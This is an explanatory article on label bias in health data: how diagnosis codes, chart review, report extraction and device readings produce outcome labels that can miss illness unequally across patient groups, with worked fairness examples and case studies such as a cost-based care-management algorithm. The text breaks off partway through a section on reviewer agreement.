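# Label bias in health data: how errors by clinicians and devices make predictions unfair

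## Where the labels in health data come from

Label bias occurs when the recorded outcomes, or labels, that medical prediction models learn from are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group of patients than for another. Hospitals use these models to warn of dangerous infections, read X-rays and identify patients who need extra care. Developers build most of them by using software to find patterns that link past patients' records to their labels, a procedure that does not correct wrong labels. Ghassemi and Nsoesie concede in *In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?* (2022) that machine learning researchers in health, themselves included, have sometimes treated recorded outcomes as facts.

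Learning by example is called supervised learning. The data for each past patient include inputs, such as age, heart rate, blood results or an image, and a label, which is the recorded outcome that the model must predict. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The finished model turns a new patient's inputs into a risk score, usually between 0 and 1. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, stress that nobody can measure this risk in one person the way they can measure blood pressure. It is an outcome rate among earlier patients whom the model treats as similar. The hospital chooses a threshold, and a score above it leads to a decision, such as alerting the nurse.

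The label stands in for the true outcome, the state of the patient that doctors want to know. Producing the label takes a lot of routine hospital work, and errors can enter at every step.

### From a sick patient to a row of data

Suppose a 72-year-old woman with a cough, a fever and growing confusion has pneumonia that has led to sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to infection. No single test confirms sepsis, as *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders on performance* points out, so anyone who wants a label for it has to construct one from records of what the staff did.

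A patient's illness is recorded only if she first reaches a hospital. Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024) note in *What is Fair?* that unequal access to care leaves some groups, including Black patients, with sparser records, and that patients on low incomes have more measurements missing. Conversely, Paulus and Kent observe that affluent communities have inflated rates of thyroid and breast cancer because doctors there look harder for these cancers.

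Next, somebody has to suspect an infection and test for it. The international definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected or confirmed infection together with a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which grades how badly the organs are failing. Databases don't record suspicion directly, so researchers look for a blood culture and antibiotics close together in time. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) counted an infection as suspected if antibiotics came up to 72 hours after a culture, or a culture came up to 24 hours after antibiotics. If the doctor attributes the woman's confusion to her age and orders neither a culture nor antibiotics, the dataset will label her as not having sepsis.

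Some teams use a stricter rule. *Improved Interpretability Without Performance Reduction in a Sepsis Prediction Risk Score* also required intravenous antibiotics on four out of seven consecutive days, so that routine cultures would not create false cases. Unless such a rule makes an exception for early deaths, it also leaves out patients who die on the second day.

The SOFA score is calculated from measurements, some of which will be missing. *The influence of gender on the epidemiology of and outcome from sepsis* scores a missing component as zero, so an organ nobody measured counts as healthy. Other measurements are recorded but wrong. Ghassemi and Nsoesie give the example of the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the finger. It is inaccurate on darker skin when oxygen is low, which is when the reading matters most.

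Then a doctor has to decide what the findings mean, which is often hard with pneumonia. CIDRAP's *VA study finds diagnostic uncertainty is common with pneumonia* reports that in 118 hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, the diagnosis changed between arrival and discharge in 57% of the stays that involved pneumonia, and doctors expressed uncertainty in 58% of the emergency department notes. In *Diagnostic discordance and differential diagnoses of community-acquired pneumonia in the emergency department*, Simon, Fuge and colleagues (2026) studied 1,385 patients whom emergency doctors in Hannover had diagnosed with pneumonia. At discharge, 663 of them, or 48%, still had that diagnosis (the abstract gives 52%, which does not fit the counts). A developer who uses the admission diagnosis as the label will therefore train on rather different patients from one who uses the discharge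 diagnosis. Discharge diagnoses can also be wrong. PSNet's *Inappropriate diagnosis of pneumonia among hospitalized adults* (2024) summarises a study of more than 17,000 patients discharged with pneumonia, in which 12% did not meet the diagnostic criteria.

After the woman goes home, the hospital translates her notes into standard diagnosis codes, largely to get paid. Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance*, measured how many sepsis cases these codes miss. Study physicians reviewed 10,334 charts from ten German hospitals and compared their own diagnoses with the codes. Out of every 100 patients with severe sepsis, about 50 had the word "sepsis" anywhere in their medical record. The hospitals coded 62% of those 50 (31 patients) and 8% of the rest (4 patients), so about a third of the true cases reached the billing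 data.

The researchers think that many patients whose records named sepsis received no code because the diagnosis often adds nothing to a German hospital's payment. The patients with a code were also sicker, and 42% of them died in hospital, compared with 28% of all patients with severe sepsis. A model trained on these codes would therefore learn mostly from severe, well-recognised cases. The data come from large teaching hospitals in 2015–2017, and Germany introduced new sepsis codes in 2023, so the exact figures should not be applied to other places and years. The wide variation between hospitals is perhaps more likely to hold elsewhere. The worst of the ten coded 11% of its true cases, and the best coded 59%.

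Last, a research team has to choose how to extract the label from the database. Sepsis-3 does not specify when sepsis begins. Cohen and colleagues compared three definitions of onset on one set of intensive care records from Boston: when the organs deteriorate, when staff suspect infection, or whichever comes earlier. They found between 867 and 2,178 stays with sepsis, depending on the definition. Switching definitions changed a standard measure of predictive performance by up to 6 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 for switching between quite different kinds of model. Much of the difference between definitions arose because each one excluded different patients for developing sepsis too soon after admission.

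### Five kinds of label and what they cost

Most labels in health datasets come from billing codes, test results, chart review, written reports, or device readings. Which of these a dataset uses depends largely on cost.

Billing codes cost researchers almost nothing because hospitals already produce them, and in Germany they cover almost every hospital. Their quality depends heavily on the disease. Klusty, Solie and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records*, selected patients by codes for traumatic spinal cord injury, and only 51% of the charts they reviewed showed a true injury. Ketchem, Vurgun and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy*, found that codes were much more accurate for eosinophilic esophagitis, an allergic inflammation of the gullet. The codes identified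 86% of the true cases, and 97% of the patients with a code had the disease. However, everyone in that sample had already had a biopsy, so the 86% leaves out patients whom no doctor sent for one.

Test results reflect the disease more directly. For eosinophilic esophagitis, a pathologist counts eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, under the microscope, and 15 or more in one field, together with symptoms, establish the diagnosis. Results already in the database are easy to reuse, but testing the remaining patients requires new appointments and, for a biopsy, some risk. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* describes the usual shortcut of labeling untested patients negative.

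In chart review, a trained person reads the whole record and decides on the label. Researchers generally trust this method most, but it is slow. Klusty and colleagues needed about 30 minutes per chart, or 55 hours for 100 patients, including a second reviewer's check of a tenth of them. At that speed, one person working full-time would need about ten years to review the roughly 40,000 patients in the Boston database. Reviewers also can't recover information that nobody wrote down, and they make mistakes. When Klusty and colleagues ran a language model over the same notes, it found several diagnoses that the experts had missed.

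Researchers extract labels from written reports to get the content of chart review as cheaply as they could get billing codes. For large public collections of chest X-rays, such as CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14, software parsed the radiologists' free text and assigned the findings, as *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. That text is often vague, and a yes-or-no label can't record uncertainty. In *Automated identification of pneumonia in chest radiograph reports in critically ill patients*, more than 40% of the reports left the diagnosis of pneumonia uncertain.

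Radiologists also leave things out of their reports. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares two ways of labeling the same 650 X-rays. Annotators who looked at the images, after settling their disagreements, marked fluid around the lungs in 136. Two annotators who worked from the reports marked it in 92 and 93. They assigned no label for fluid to about two thirds of the X-rays, presumably because the radiologist had not mentioned it, and better software for reading reports would not close that gap.

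Language models have made extraction much faster and cheaper. In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, physicians spent about 1,025 hours reviewing 1,336 breast cancer cases by hand; with a language model, 1,734 cases took about 96 hours and $260 in computing charges. Ketchem and colleagues paid 50 to 80 cents per patient for work that would have taken a clinician 15 to 20 minutes. The results can still be wrong. The model that Klusty and colleagues used flagged 14 patients for stroke, but experts agreed with only 3 of those flags, partly because the instructions were too loose.

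One compromise is to have software propose labels and specialists check them. For *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), three radiologists from a pool of 17 checked each set of machine-made labels against the image. Seeing the proposed labels may have inclined them to agree.

Device readings, such as oxygen saturation from a pulse oximeter, are the easiest labels to collect because a monitor can store them automatically. The more accurate measurement of oxygen requires blood from an artery, so many fewer patients have one.

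### Errors in the label and errors in the model

Label sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the record lists as ill. Label specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the record lists as healthy. Schwarzkopf and colleagues put sensitivity at 34.4% and specificity at 99.8% for severe sepsis in German billing data. In 1,000 admissions, about 33 patients have severe sepsis, and 11 of them have the code. Of the 967 patients without severe sepsis, 2 have the code. A patient with the code very probably had severe sepsis, but a missing code is only weak evidence that a patient did not.

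Both figures describe the record and would be the same if no model existed. Model sensitivity, also called the true positive rate, is the share of ill patients whom the model flags. Write Y for the true outcome, L for the label and D for the model's decision, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and read the upright bar as "among patients with":

- label sensitivity = P(L = 1 | Y = 1)
- label specificity = P(L = 0 | Y = 0)
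- model sensitivity = P(D = 1 | Y = 1)

Developers seldom have Y, the patient's true condition, so the sensitivity they report is usually P(D = 1 | L = 1), the share of labeled patients whom the model flags. A sepsis model that flags 80% of the coded patients scores 80% on this measure, regardless of how many it flags among the 22 uncoded septic patients in every 1,000 admissions.

### Four ways for a model to be fair

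A fairness audit compares a model's errors or calibration between groups of patients. In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 200 of whom are truly ill. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the ill patients and 20% of the healthy ones. The last row of the table differs only in that 300 patients in group B are ill.

| Counts by true outcome | Ill, flagged | Ill, not flagged | Healthy, flagged | Healthy, not flagged |
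|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 160 | 40 | 160 | 640 |
| Group B | 160 | 40 | 160 | 640 |
| Group B, if 300 were ill | 240 | 60 | 140 | 560 |

A table of this kind, which sorts patients by true outcome and by the model's decision, is a confusion table. Three of the common fairness measures follow from it directly, and calibration needs the risk scores themselves:

- Equal sensitivity: the model flags the same share of ill patients in each group. Here that is 160 of 200, or 80%, in both. Gao and colleagues list this as "equal opportunity".
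- Equal false positive rate: the model flags the same share of healthy patients in each group, here 160 of 800, or 20%.
- Equal positive predictive value: among flagged patients, the same share is ill in each group, here 160 of 320, or 50%.
- Calibration within groups: among patients with a score of 0.3, 30% are ill in group A and 30% in group B, and likewise for every other score.

In the first two rows, where illness rates are equal, the model passes all three tests that the table allows. It fails one of them in the last row, which scales up an example by Paulus and Kent in which one group has more illness. Sensitivity and the false positive rate are still 80% and 20%, but the positive predictive value in group B is now 240 of 380, or 63%, so a flagged person in group B has a higher risk than a flagged person in group A. Paulus and Kent show that, for a flag to mean the same risk in both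 groups in their example, the false positive rate in the group with more illness would have to rise to about 39%.

When illness rates differ, only perfect prediction can give two groups both equal error rates and good calibration, so whoever runs the audit has to decide which errors matter most. Gao and colleagues suggest equal sensitivity where a missed illness does the most harm. They favour equalising both error rates for rapid COVID-19 screening in emergency departments, because missed cases leave patients without proper monitoring and false alarms lead to needless tests for healthy people.

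## What makes a label error a bias

The fairness measures above sort patients by whether they are truly ill. An auditor usually has only the labels, which can miss more illness in one group than in the other. In the earlier example, groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 200 of them truly ill. Suppose the labels never mark a healthy patient as ill, but correctly identify only 90% of the ill patients in group A and 60% of those in group B.

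| | Truly ill | Ill, with label | Ill, no label | Healthy, no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 180 | 20 | 800 |
| Group B | 200 | 120 | 80 | 800 |

The label misses an ill patient in group B four times as often as one in group A. This is label bias: among patients with the same true outcome, the label still depends on the group. Write G for the group, and keep Y for the true outcome and L for the label. A label is unbiased if

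A label error is a bias when its rate differs between groups. Let Y be a patient's true condition, L the recorded label, and G the patient's group. Label errors are unbiased between groups A and B if P(L = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(L = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 1 and y = 0. Labels that meet this condition can still contain errors, but the false negative rate is the same in both groups, and so is the false positive rate.

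For y = 1, the equation compares the label's sensitivity in the two groups, which here is 90% in one and 60% in the other. For y = 0, it compares the share of healthy patients wrongly labeled as ill, which is zero in both groups. The label is biased if the groups differ in either comparison. When the label is an amount, such as a cost in dollars, the same test compares the amounts recorded for equally ill patients in each group.

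Epidemiologists have long called this problem differential misclassification. Suppose they want to know whether smoking causes a lung disease. If doctors look harder for the disease in smokers, label sensitivity is higher among smokers, and smoking will seem more harmful than it is. If label sensitivity and specificity are the same for smokers and non-smokers, the misclassification is non-differential. Label bias is the same problem with the patient's group in place of smoking. Paulus and Kent use the epidemiologists' language in describing an outcome as "differentially ascertained" across groups, but they also count it as label bias when an outcome means different things in different groups.

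By this definition, a label can be biased even if nobody treats the groups differently. Suppose two groups each have 200 ill patients, and the label catches every severe case and half of the mild ones in both. If 160 of the ill patients in group A are severe cases, the label catches 160 + 20 = 180. If only 40 are severe in group B, it catches 40 + 80 = 120. The records then miss 10% of the illness in group A and 40% in group B, even though doctors treat equally sick patients alike. The German billing codes for sepsis may work somewhat like this, since the patients with a code were sicker than the rest.

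### Noise, small samples and faulty inputs

Random errors are easy to confuse with label bias because both make the labels less accurate. If a label with random errors identified 75% of the ill patients in each group, it would identify 150 in group A and 150 in group B. It would miss 100 patients in total, as many as the biased label does, so both labels would have a sensitivity of 75% across all 400 ill patients. An accuracy figure for the whole dataset therefore cannot show whether the labels are biased. Even equal error rates can hide part of a difference between groups. If 300 patients in group B were ill, the label with random errors would identify 150 patients in group A and 225 in group B, and a true gap of 100 patients would look like a gap of 75.

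Sampling bias means a dataset contains too few patients from one group, so the model mostly fits the others. Paulus and Kent give the example of the influential Framingham Heart Study, which recruited its participants from one racially homogeneous town in Massachusetts. Doctors who rely on it can over- or undertreat patients from some ethnic minorities. Recruiting more patients can reduce sampling bias but not label bias. With ten times as many patients in group B, 1,200 of 2,000 ill patients would be labeled ill, and researchers would only estimate the wrong rate, 12%, more precisely.

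Errors can also occur in a model's inputs, and Paulus and Kent call this feature bias. A past diagnosis may be an input in one model and the label in another, so if doctors diagnose one group less readily, the errors affect both models. A developer can usually detect feature bias, and sampling bias as well, by checking the model's performance in each group separately, provided that each group has enough patients. This check fails for label bias because it measures performance against the biased labels. Paulus and Kent conclude that recognising label bias takes outside knowledge of how the data were produced.

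### Why recorded rates are not enough

In the running example, the records show illness in 18% of group A and 12% of group B. A developer who sees only these figures might reasonably conclude that group B is healthier. But a recorded rate depends on the label as well as on the disease:

recorded rate = true rate × label sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − label specificity)

Without false positives, the second term is zero, and the recorded rate in group B is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. Many other pairs of numbers multiply to 0.12.

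| Truly ill in group B | Label sensitivity | Ill, with label |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100% | 120 |
| 150 | 80% | 120 |
| 200 | 60% | 120 |
| 300 | 40% | 120 |

If the label catches every case in group B, then group B has less illness than group A, but if it catches only 40% of them, group B has 50% more. The recorded rate fits all four possibilities equally well. A larger dataset would not help, because there is one equation with two unknowns, the true rate and the label's sensitivity, and one of them has to come from another source.

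Equal recorded rates don't prove a label is sound either. Suppose the label in group B also marks 60 of the 800 healthy patients as ill. The records now show 180 ill patients in each group, and the true rates are equal too. But in group B, the label still misses 80 ill patients and wrongly marks 60 healthy ones.

It can be hard to tell whether a real case is label bias. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) discusses a risk score that helps hospitals decide which heart failure patients to admit to intensive and specialist care. In the data behind the score, Black patients died in hospital less often than other patients, which researchers had not expected. Hospitals rarely miscount deaths, so label error is an unlikely explanation. Coots and colleagues suggest that the Black patients who reached this care may have had better access to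 doctors beforehand and so been healthier. In that case the difference was real in these hospitals, but the score could underestimate the risk for Black patients in a hospital that serves poorer people.

Mistaking a real difference for label bias also does harm. Coots and colleagues applied a standard lung cancer calculator to participants in a large US screening trial. About 74% of Black participants and 62% of white participants had an estimated risk above 2%, the level above which a scan's benefits outweigh its downsides. Someone who regarded the gap as an error could equalize the rates by raising the threshold for Black participants to about 2.6%, but those with risks between 2% and 2.6% would then lose a scan that they could expect to benefit from.

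Better measurement can sometimes settle the question. For a diabetes model, Coots and colleagues used data on about 18,000 people from a national health survey that included a blood test and asked whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes. A label that combines the two probably captures the disease well. A label based only on the survey question would record only diagnosed cases, so a model trained on it could underestimate the risk in groups with less access to doctors.

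### Cost as a label for illness

The best-known case of label bias involves a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the true outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients with complex illnesses for extra care. The chosen patients received help from dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. By industry estimates, algorithms of this type were applied to roughly 200 million people a year.

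Outsiders rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but these researchers had its inputs, its predictions and the label it was built to predict, along with the patients' health records. Their main sample was 43,539 white and 6,079 Black insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th percentile, the primary care doctor received information about them and considered whether to enrol them.

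At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a gap of 26.3%. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, as well as higher cholesterol. These measurements are important because the count of conditions relies on recorded diagnoses, which can be missing. If doctors underdiagnosed Black patients, the true gap was wider than 26.3%.

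However, the algorithm looked fair when judged by costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The problem was that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, or $1,144 less when the researchers also matched the specific conditions. A smaller share of the spending on Black patients went to inpatient surgery and specialists, and a larger share went to emergency visits and dialysis.

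This fits the definition because the label is lower for Black patients at the same level of illness. The only difference is that the label is an amount instead of a yes or no. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

The study does not establish why the costs differ. Obermeyer and colleagues think poverty plays a part, since even insured people may lack transport, child care or time off work. They also point to discrimination and mistrust, and cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

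The researchers simulated a correction to estimate how many places in the programme the bias affected. They replaced white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients near the threshold were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm probably could not raise the share that much, because the simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which an algorithm would have to predict.

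Retraining gives a more realistic figure. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in their label, again without race. They used two thirds of the data for training and the remaining third for testing. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of Black patients |
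|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients. All three models performed reasonably well on all the outcomes, so a developer who compared only their accuracy would have seen little sign of how much the choice of outcome mattered.

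Doctors had the final say on most enrolments but changed the share of Black patients very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83). Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label. It suits this purpose if the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. The health systems assumed that they do, but the study did not test this.

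### What followed

The article did not name the algorithm or the company behind it. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight of the largest US health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment. The Society had compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

*Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a course reader for data science students by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints the article, which describes the manufacturer's response. The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested keeping the inputs and training process but replacing cost with an index that combined predicted health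 and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The article mentions a plan to include such improvements in a future version of the algorithm but does not report their release.

Reviewing the case five years later, Coots and colleagues agree that a careful choice of label can fix or prevent label bias, at least in some circumstances. They describe a similar problem in heart disease calculators. The Framingham Risk Score predicted only coronary heart disease. The later pooled cohort equations still left out heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. If the true outcome is any cardiovascular disease, a label without heart failure misses a larger share of cases among Black patients, even if every coronary diagnosis is correct. The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations include heart failure.

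Much of the debate about race in medical algorithms has been about whether formulas, such as those for kidney function, should use race as an input. Removing race does not fix a biased label, and the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had a biased label even though it never used race.

### Proxies that cause the outcome

Medical costs result from illness, but other proxies come before the outcome they stand for. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) represents both situations with causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. A proxy can be downstream of the true outcome, as a diagnosis code is of a disease, or upstream of it, as high blood pressure is of a stroke. Medical researchers call an upstream proxy a surrogate outcome, and they often use one when the real outcome would take years to appear.

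The condition for an unbiased proxy depends on the direction of the arrow:

- A downstream proxy is unbiased if, among patients with the same true outcome, the proxy does not depend on the group. This is the definition given above.
- An upstream proxy is unbiased if, among patients with the same proxy value, the true outcome does not depend on the group.

An invented example shows why the direction matters. In two groups of 1,000 people, 400 in group A and 200 in group B have high blood pressure. In both groups, 20% of the people with high blood pressure have a stroke, and so do 5% of the others. Group A has 80 + 30 = 110 strokes, and group B has 40 + 40 = 80. High blood pressure carries the same risk in both groups, so it is an unbiased upstream proxy. Someone applying the downstream condition would wrongly call it biased, because 73% of the stroke patients in group A had high blood pressure,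 compared with 50% in group B.

Mhasawade and colleagues then work out which conclusions about calibration on the proxy also hold for the true outcome. They use sufficiency, a slightly weaker condition than calibration. It requires that, among patients with the same score, the outcome is equally common in every group, even if its rate does not equal the score. In the table, "equal" means the model meets this condition.

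| | Unbiased proxy | Biased proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream of the true outcome | Unequal on the proxy implies unequal on the truth. Equal on the proxy implies equal on the truth only with extra assumptions. | With extra assumptions, equal on the proxy implies unequal on the truth. |
| Upstream of the true outcome | Equal on the proxy implies equal on the truth. Unequal on the proxy implies unequal on the truth only with extra assumptions. | With extra assumptions, equal on the proxy implies unequal on the truth. |

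The running example has a biased downstream label. Suppose that, at every score, the label is correct for 90% of ill patients in group A and 60% in group B. If the records show 18% of patients in each group as ill at some score, the model looks equally good for both groups. But 18% is 90% of 20% and 60% of 30%, so 20% of these patients are truly ill in group A and 30% in group B. Obermeyer and colleagues found the same pattern in patients with equal scores, who had similar costs but different levels of illness.

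The main extra assumption is faithfulness, which means that two quantities are unrelated only when the graph implies it, not because two effects cancel. The label with 60 false positives in group B breaks this assumption. At a score where 20% of patients in both groups are truly ill, 18% of group A are recorded as ill. In group B, 12% are correctly recorded as ill and 6% are wrongly recorded as ill, which also makes 18%. The model is therefore equal across the groups on both the label and the truth, even though the label is biased.

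A proxy must also carry enough information about the truth, or noise could hide a real difference. Mhasawade and colleagues leave the exact conditions to future work, but the formula for recorded rates gives the answer in the simplest case, where outcome and label are both yes or no and the errors depend only on the true outcome. Equal recorded rates then imply equal true rates whenever the label's sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, meaning the label is better than a coin toss. The auditor also needs enough patients to detect the difference.

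Another assumption in all of these graphs is that the patient's other characteristics affect the later variable only through the earlier one. For a diagnosis code, this means that age, severity and choice of hospital have no influence on which ill patients receive the code. Real codes probably violate this assumption, as the wide variation between German hospitals in coding sepsis suggests. Even the conclusions that the table lists without extra assumptions may then not hold.

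Mhasawade and colleagues also propose a statistical definition that needs no graph. Let S be the best possible prediction of the label from a patient's characteristics and group. The label is biased if patients with the same S have different true outcome rates in the two groups:

E[Y | S, G = A] ≠ E[Y | S, G = B], where S = E[L | X, G] and X stands for the patient's characteristics.

This statistical test can disagree with the definition based on label errors. For example, the label that catches every severe case and half of the mild ones passes the test if the inputs reveal exactly who is severely ill, mildly ill or healthy, because patients with equal scores are then equally likely to be ill in both groups. But the label still misses four times as many ill patients in group B as in group A.

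The researchers checked their results on simulated data, in which they knew the true outcome. They generated 10,000 cases for each of four causal graphs, trained models on half and tested them on the rest. With downstream proxies, a model trained on a biased proxy performed equally well across groups when tested on that proxy, but not when tested on the true outcome. Testing it against an unbiased proxy also revealed the gap between groups, although the gap looked smaller when that proxy was noisier. These simulations confirm the reasoning, but they cannot show that hospital data follow the same graphs.

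A second experiment, closer to practice, used synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to imitate their hospital data. Mhasawade and colleagues first trained a model to predict cost without using race. At the 55th percentile of the model's scores, white patients had higher costs than Black patients with the same score, while Black patients had more chronic conditions. A developer who trusted cost as a label would conclude that the model overestimated Black patients' costs, and might add race to the inputs to correct this. When Mhasawade and colleagues added race, costs at that percentile became equal but the gap in chronic conditions grew, so making the model fairer by the biased label made it less fair by the measure of illness.

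That reading depends on the number of chronic conditions being an unbiased proxy, which the experiment assumed. Mhasawade and colleagues need at least one unbiased proxy to detect a biased one, and they do not know whether it is possible to do so without one. Researchers also cannot determine the causal graph from the data alone. Kusner and Loftus, in an essay that Stoyanovich and Wood also reprint, explain that many different causal models could have produced the same dataset, so researchers need experiments and expert knowledge as well.

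### An accurate label for the wrong question

The definitions so far take the true outcome as given. In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Tal (2023) argues that bias often starts with what the label is supposed to measure. Target specification bias arises when a label measures something other than what decision-makers want to know. It can occur even if every label is correct.

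In Tal's main example, from 1995, Rich Caruana was on a team developing models to help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The label was whether the patient died. Caruana's neural network predicted this well, ranking a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived about 86% of the time. But another algorithm, trained on the same data, learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors said this was probably because they often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept many of them alive. The death records were accurate, but a hospital that followed this model would have given patients with asthma low priority for admission.

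Whether this counts as label bias depends on the choice of Y. If Y is death under the care that patients actually received, the label has no errors and so no bias. But doctors deciding whom to admit want to know who would die if all patients received the same care. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 patients with asthma would die under ordinary care and that intensive care saves 90 of them, leaving 60 recorded deaths. Of 1,000 other patients, who all receive ordinary care, 100 die. If Y is death under ordinary care, label sensitivity is 40% (60 of 150) for patients with asthma and 100% for the others. The recorded risks are 6% and 10%, but under equal care they would be 15% and 10%.

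The definition therefore covers Tal's case once somebody has stated the right outcome. But the labels are much harder to check than a diagnosis, which a better test can show to be wrong. No test can identify the 90 patients whom intensive care saved, because nobody saw what would have happened to them without it. Researchers have to estimate such outcomes from causal assumptions or randomized trials.

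Target specification bias is also broader than label bias. If treatment had saved the same share of patients in both groups, the records would understate the danger equally for both. The label would still measure the wrong thing, but it would not be biased between the groups.

Poor care can distort the record in the opposite direction. Paulus and Kent consider models that predict death in intensive care to help doctors judge when further treatment is futile. More patients die in hospitals that treat less aggressively or provide worse care, and a model trained on those hospitals' records may assign a high risk of death to the kinds of patients they serve. Doctors may then withdraw treatment from similar patients earlier, and the resulting deaths will seem to confirm the prediction.

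Skin cancer is harder to classify. A biopsy detects it reliably, but doctors in the US typically diagnose Black patients at a later stage, so the data may contain few of their early cancers. Tal regards this as another mismatch of targets, because decision makers want the diagnosis a patient would have received if diagnosis worked equally well for Black and white patients. The problem can also be described without a hypothetical diagnosis. If the developer labels everyone without a biopsy as healthy, the missed cancers are ordinary label errors that are more common among Black patients. If the dataset includes only patients who had a biopsy, every label may be correct, and the missing early cases are a sampling problem.

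People sometimes disagree about which outcome a model should predict. Some lung cancer models predict who will develop the disease, and another predicts how many years of life a person would gain from screening. Coots and colleagues report a concern that the second target disadvantages Black people because they have a lower life expectancy in the US, which researchers attribute to social conditions such as income. This estimate could be entirely accurate, so someone who objects to it has to argue that screening should go to the people most likely to have cancer, even if others would gain more years, and checking the labels cannot settle that disagreement.

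## Labels that rest on clinicians' judgement

After a team chooses an outcome to predict, someone often still has to decide which patients had it. No single test can show whether a patient had sepsis, schizophrenia or a normal chest X-ray, so the label records one clinician's opinion or a compromise between several. Many studies have measured how often clinicians disagree, but far fewer have measured whether their errors affect one group of patients more than others, and without that comparison nobody can tell random error from bias.

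### How chart review works

A chart review starts with a case definition, a written rule for what counts as a case. For pneumonia, it might require a new shadow on the chest X-ray plus either fever or a high white cell count. The team turns the rule into an abstraction form, which lists the facts to look for in each record, and trains reviewers on practice charts. Two reviewers then read some or all of the charts independently, and a third settles their disagreements.

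*Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement* had a separate protocol for each disease. Two abstractors read the same half of the charts, and a physician decided the cases on which they differed. *Effect of a multi-component palliative care intervention on goals of care discussions* used abstractors who ranged from medical students to faculty. The team double-checked only the items they expected to cause errors, such as whether anyone had discussed the goals of care with a critically ill patient.

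Hospitals and research teams also differ in how they prepare reviewers. Before their study of German sepsis codes, Schwarzkopf and colleagues tested whether two physicians at each hospital agreed well enough on 40 random charts, but many teams do less. Reviewers also differ in how much they know about the patient. Schwarzkopf and colleagues hid the billing codes from their reviewers but could not hide the codes that appeared in the charts themselves. Reviewers usually learn the patient's sex and race as well, because the notes mention them, and hiding these details means editing every record.

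Even a perfect reviewer depends on what the treating doctor wrote. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that shows how much this can matter. The trial randomly assigned 66 emergency physicians in San Diego to receive prompt feedback on their sepsis care or to continue as usual. The outcome was compliance with a US quality measure for sepsis, whose steps include a large infusion of fluid unless the doctor documents a good reason to give less.

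Recorded compliance was 82.9% with feedback and 70.1% without. Most of the difference came from the fluid step, which reviewers marked as incomplete for 1.7% of patients in the feedback group and 13.2% in the other. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may have documented their reasons better without changing the treatment much. Two patients who receive the same care can therefore get different labels if one doctor writes an extra sentence. If doctors write less about one group of patients, chart review will produce biased labels even when the reviewers make no mistakes.

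### Agreement and accuracy

Two reviewers will agree on many patients by luck, especially when few patients have the disease. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

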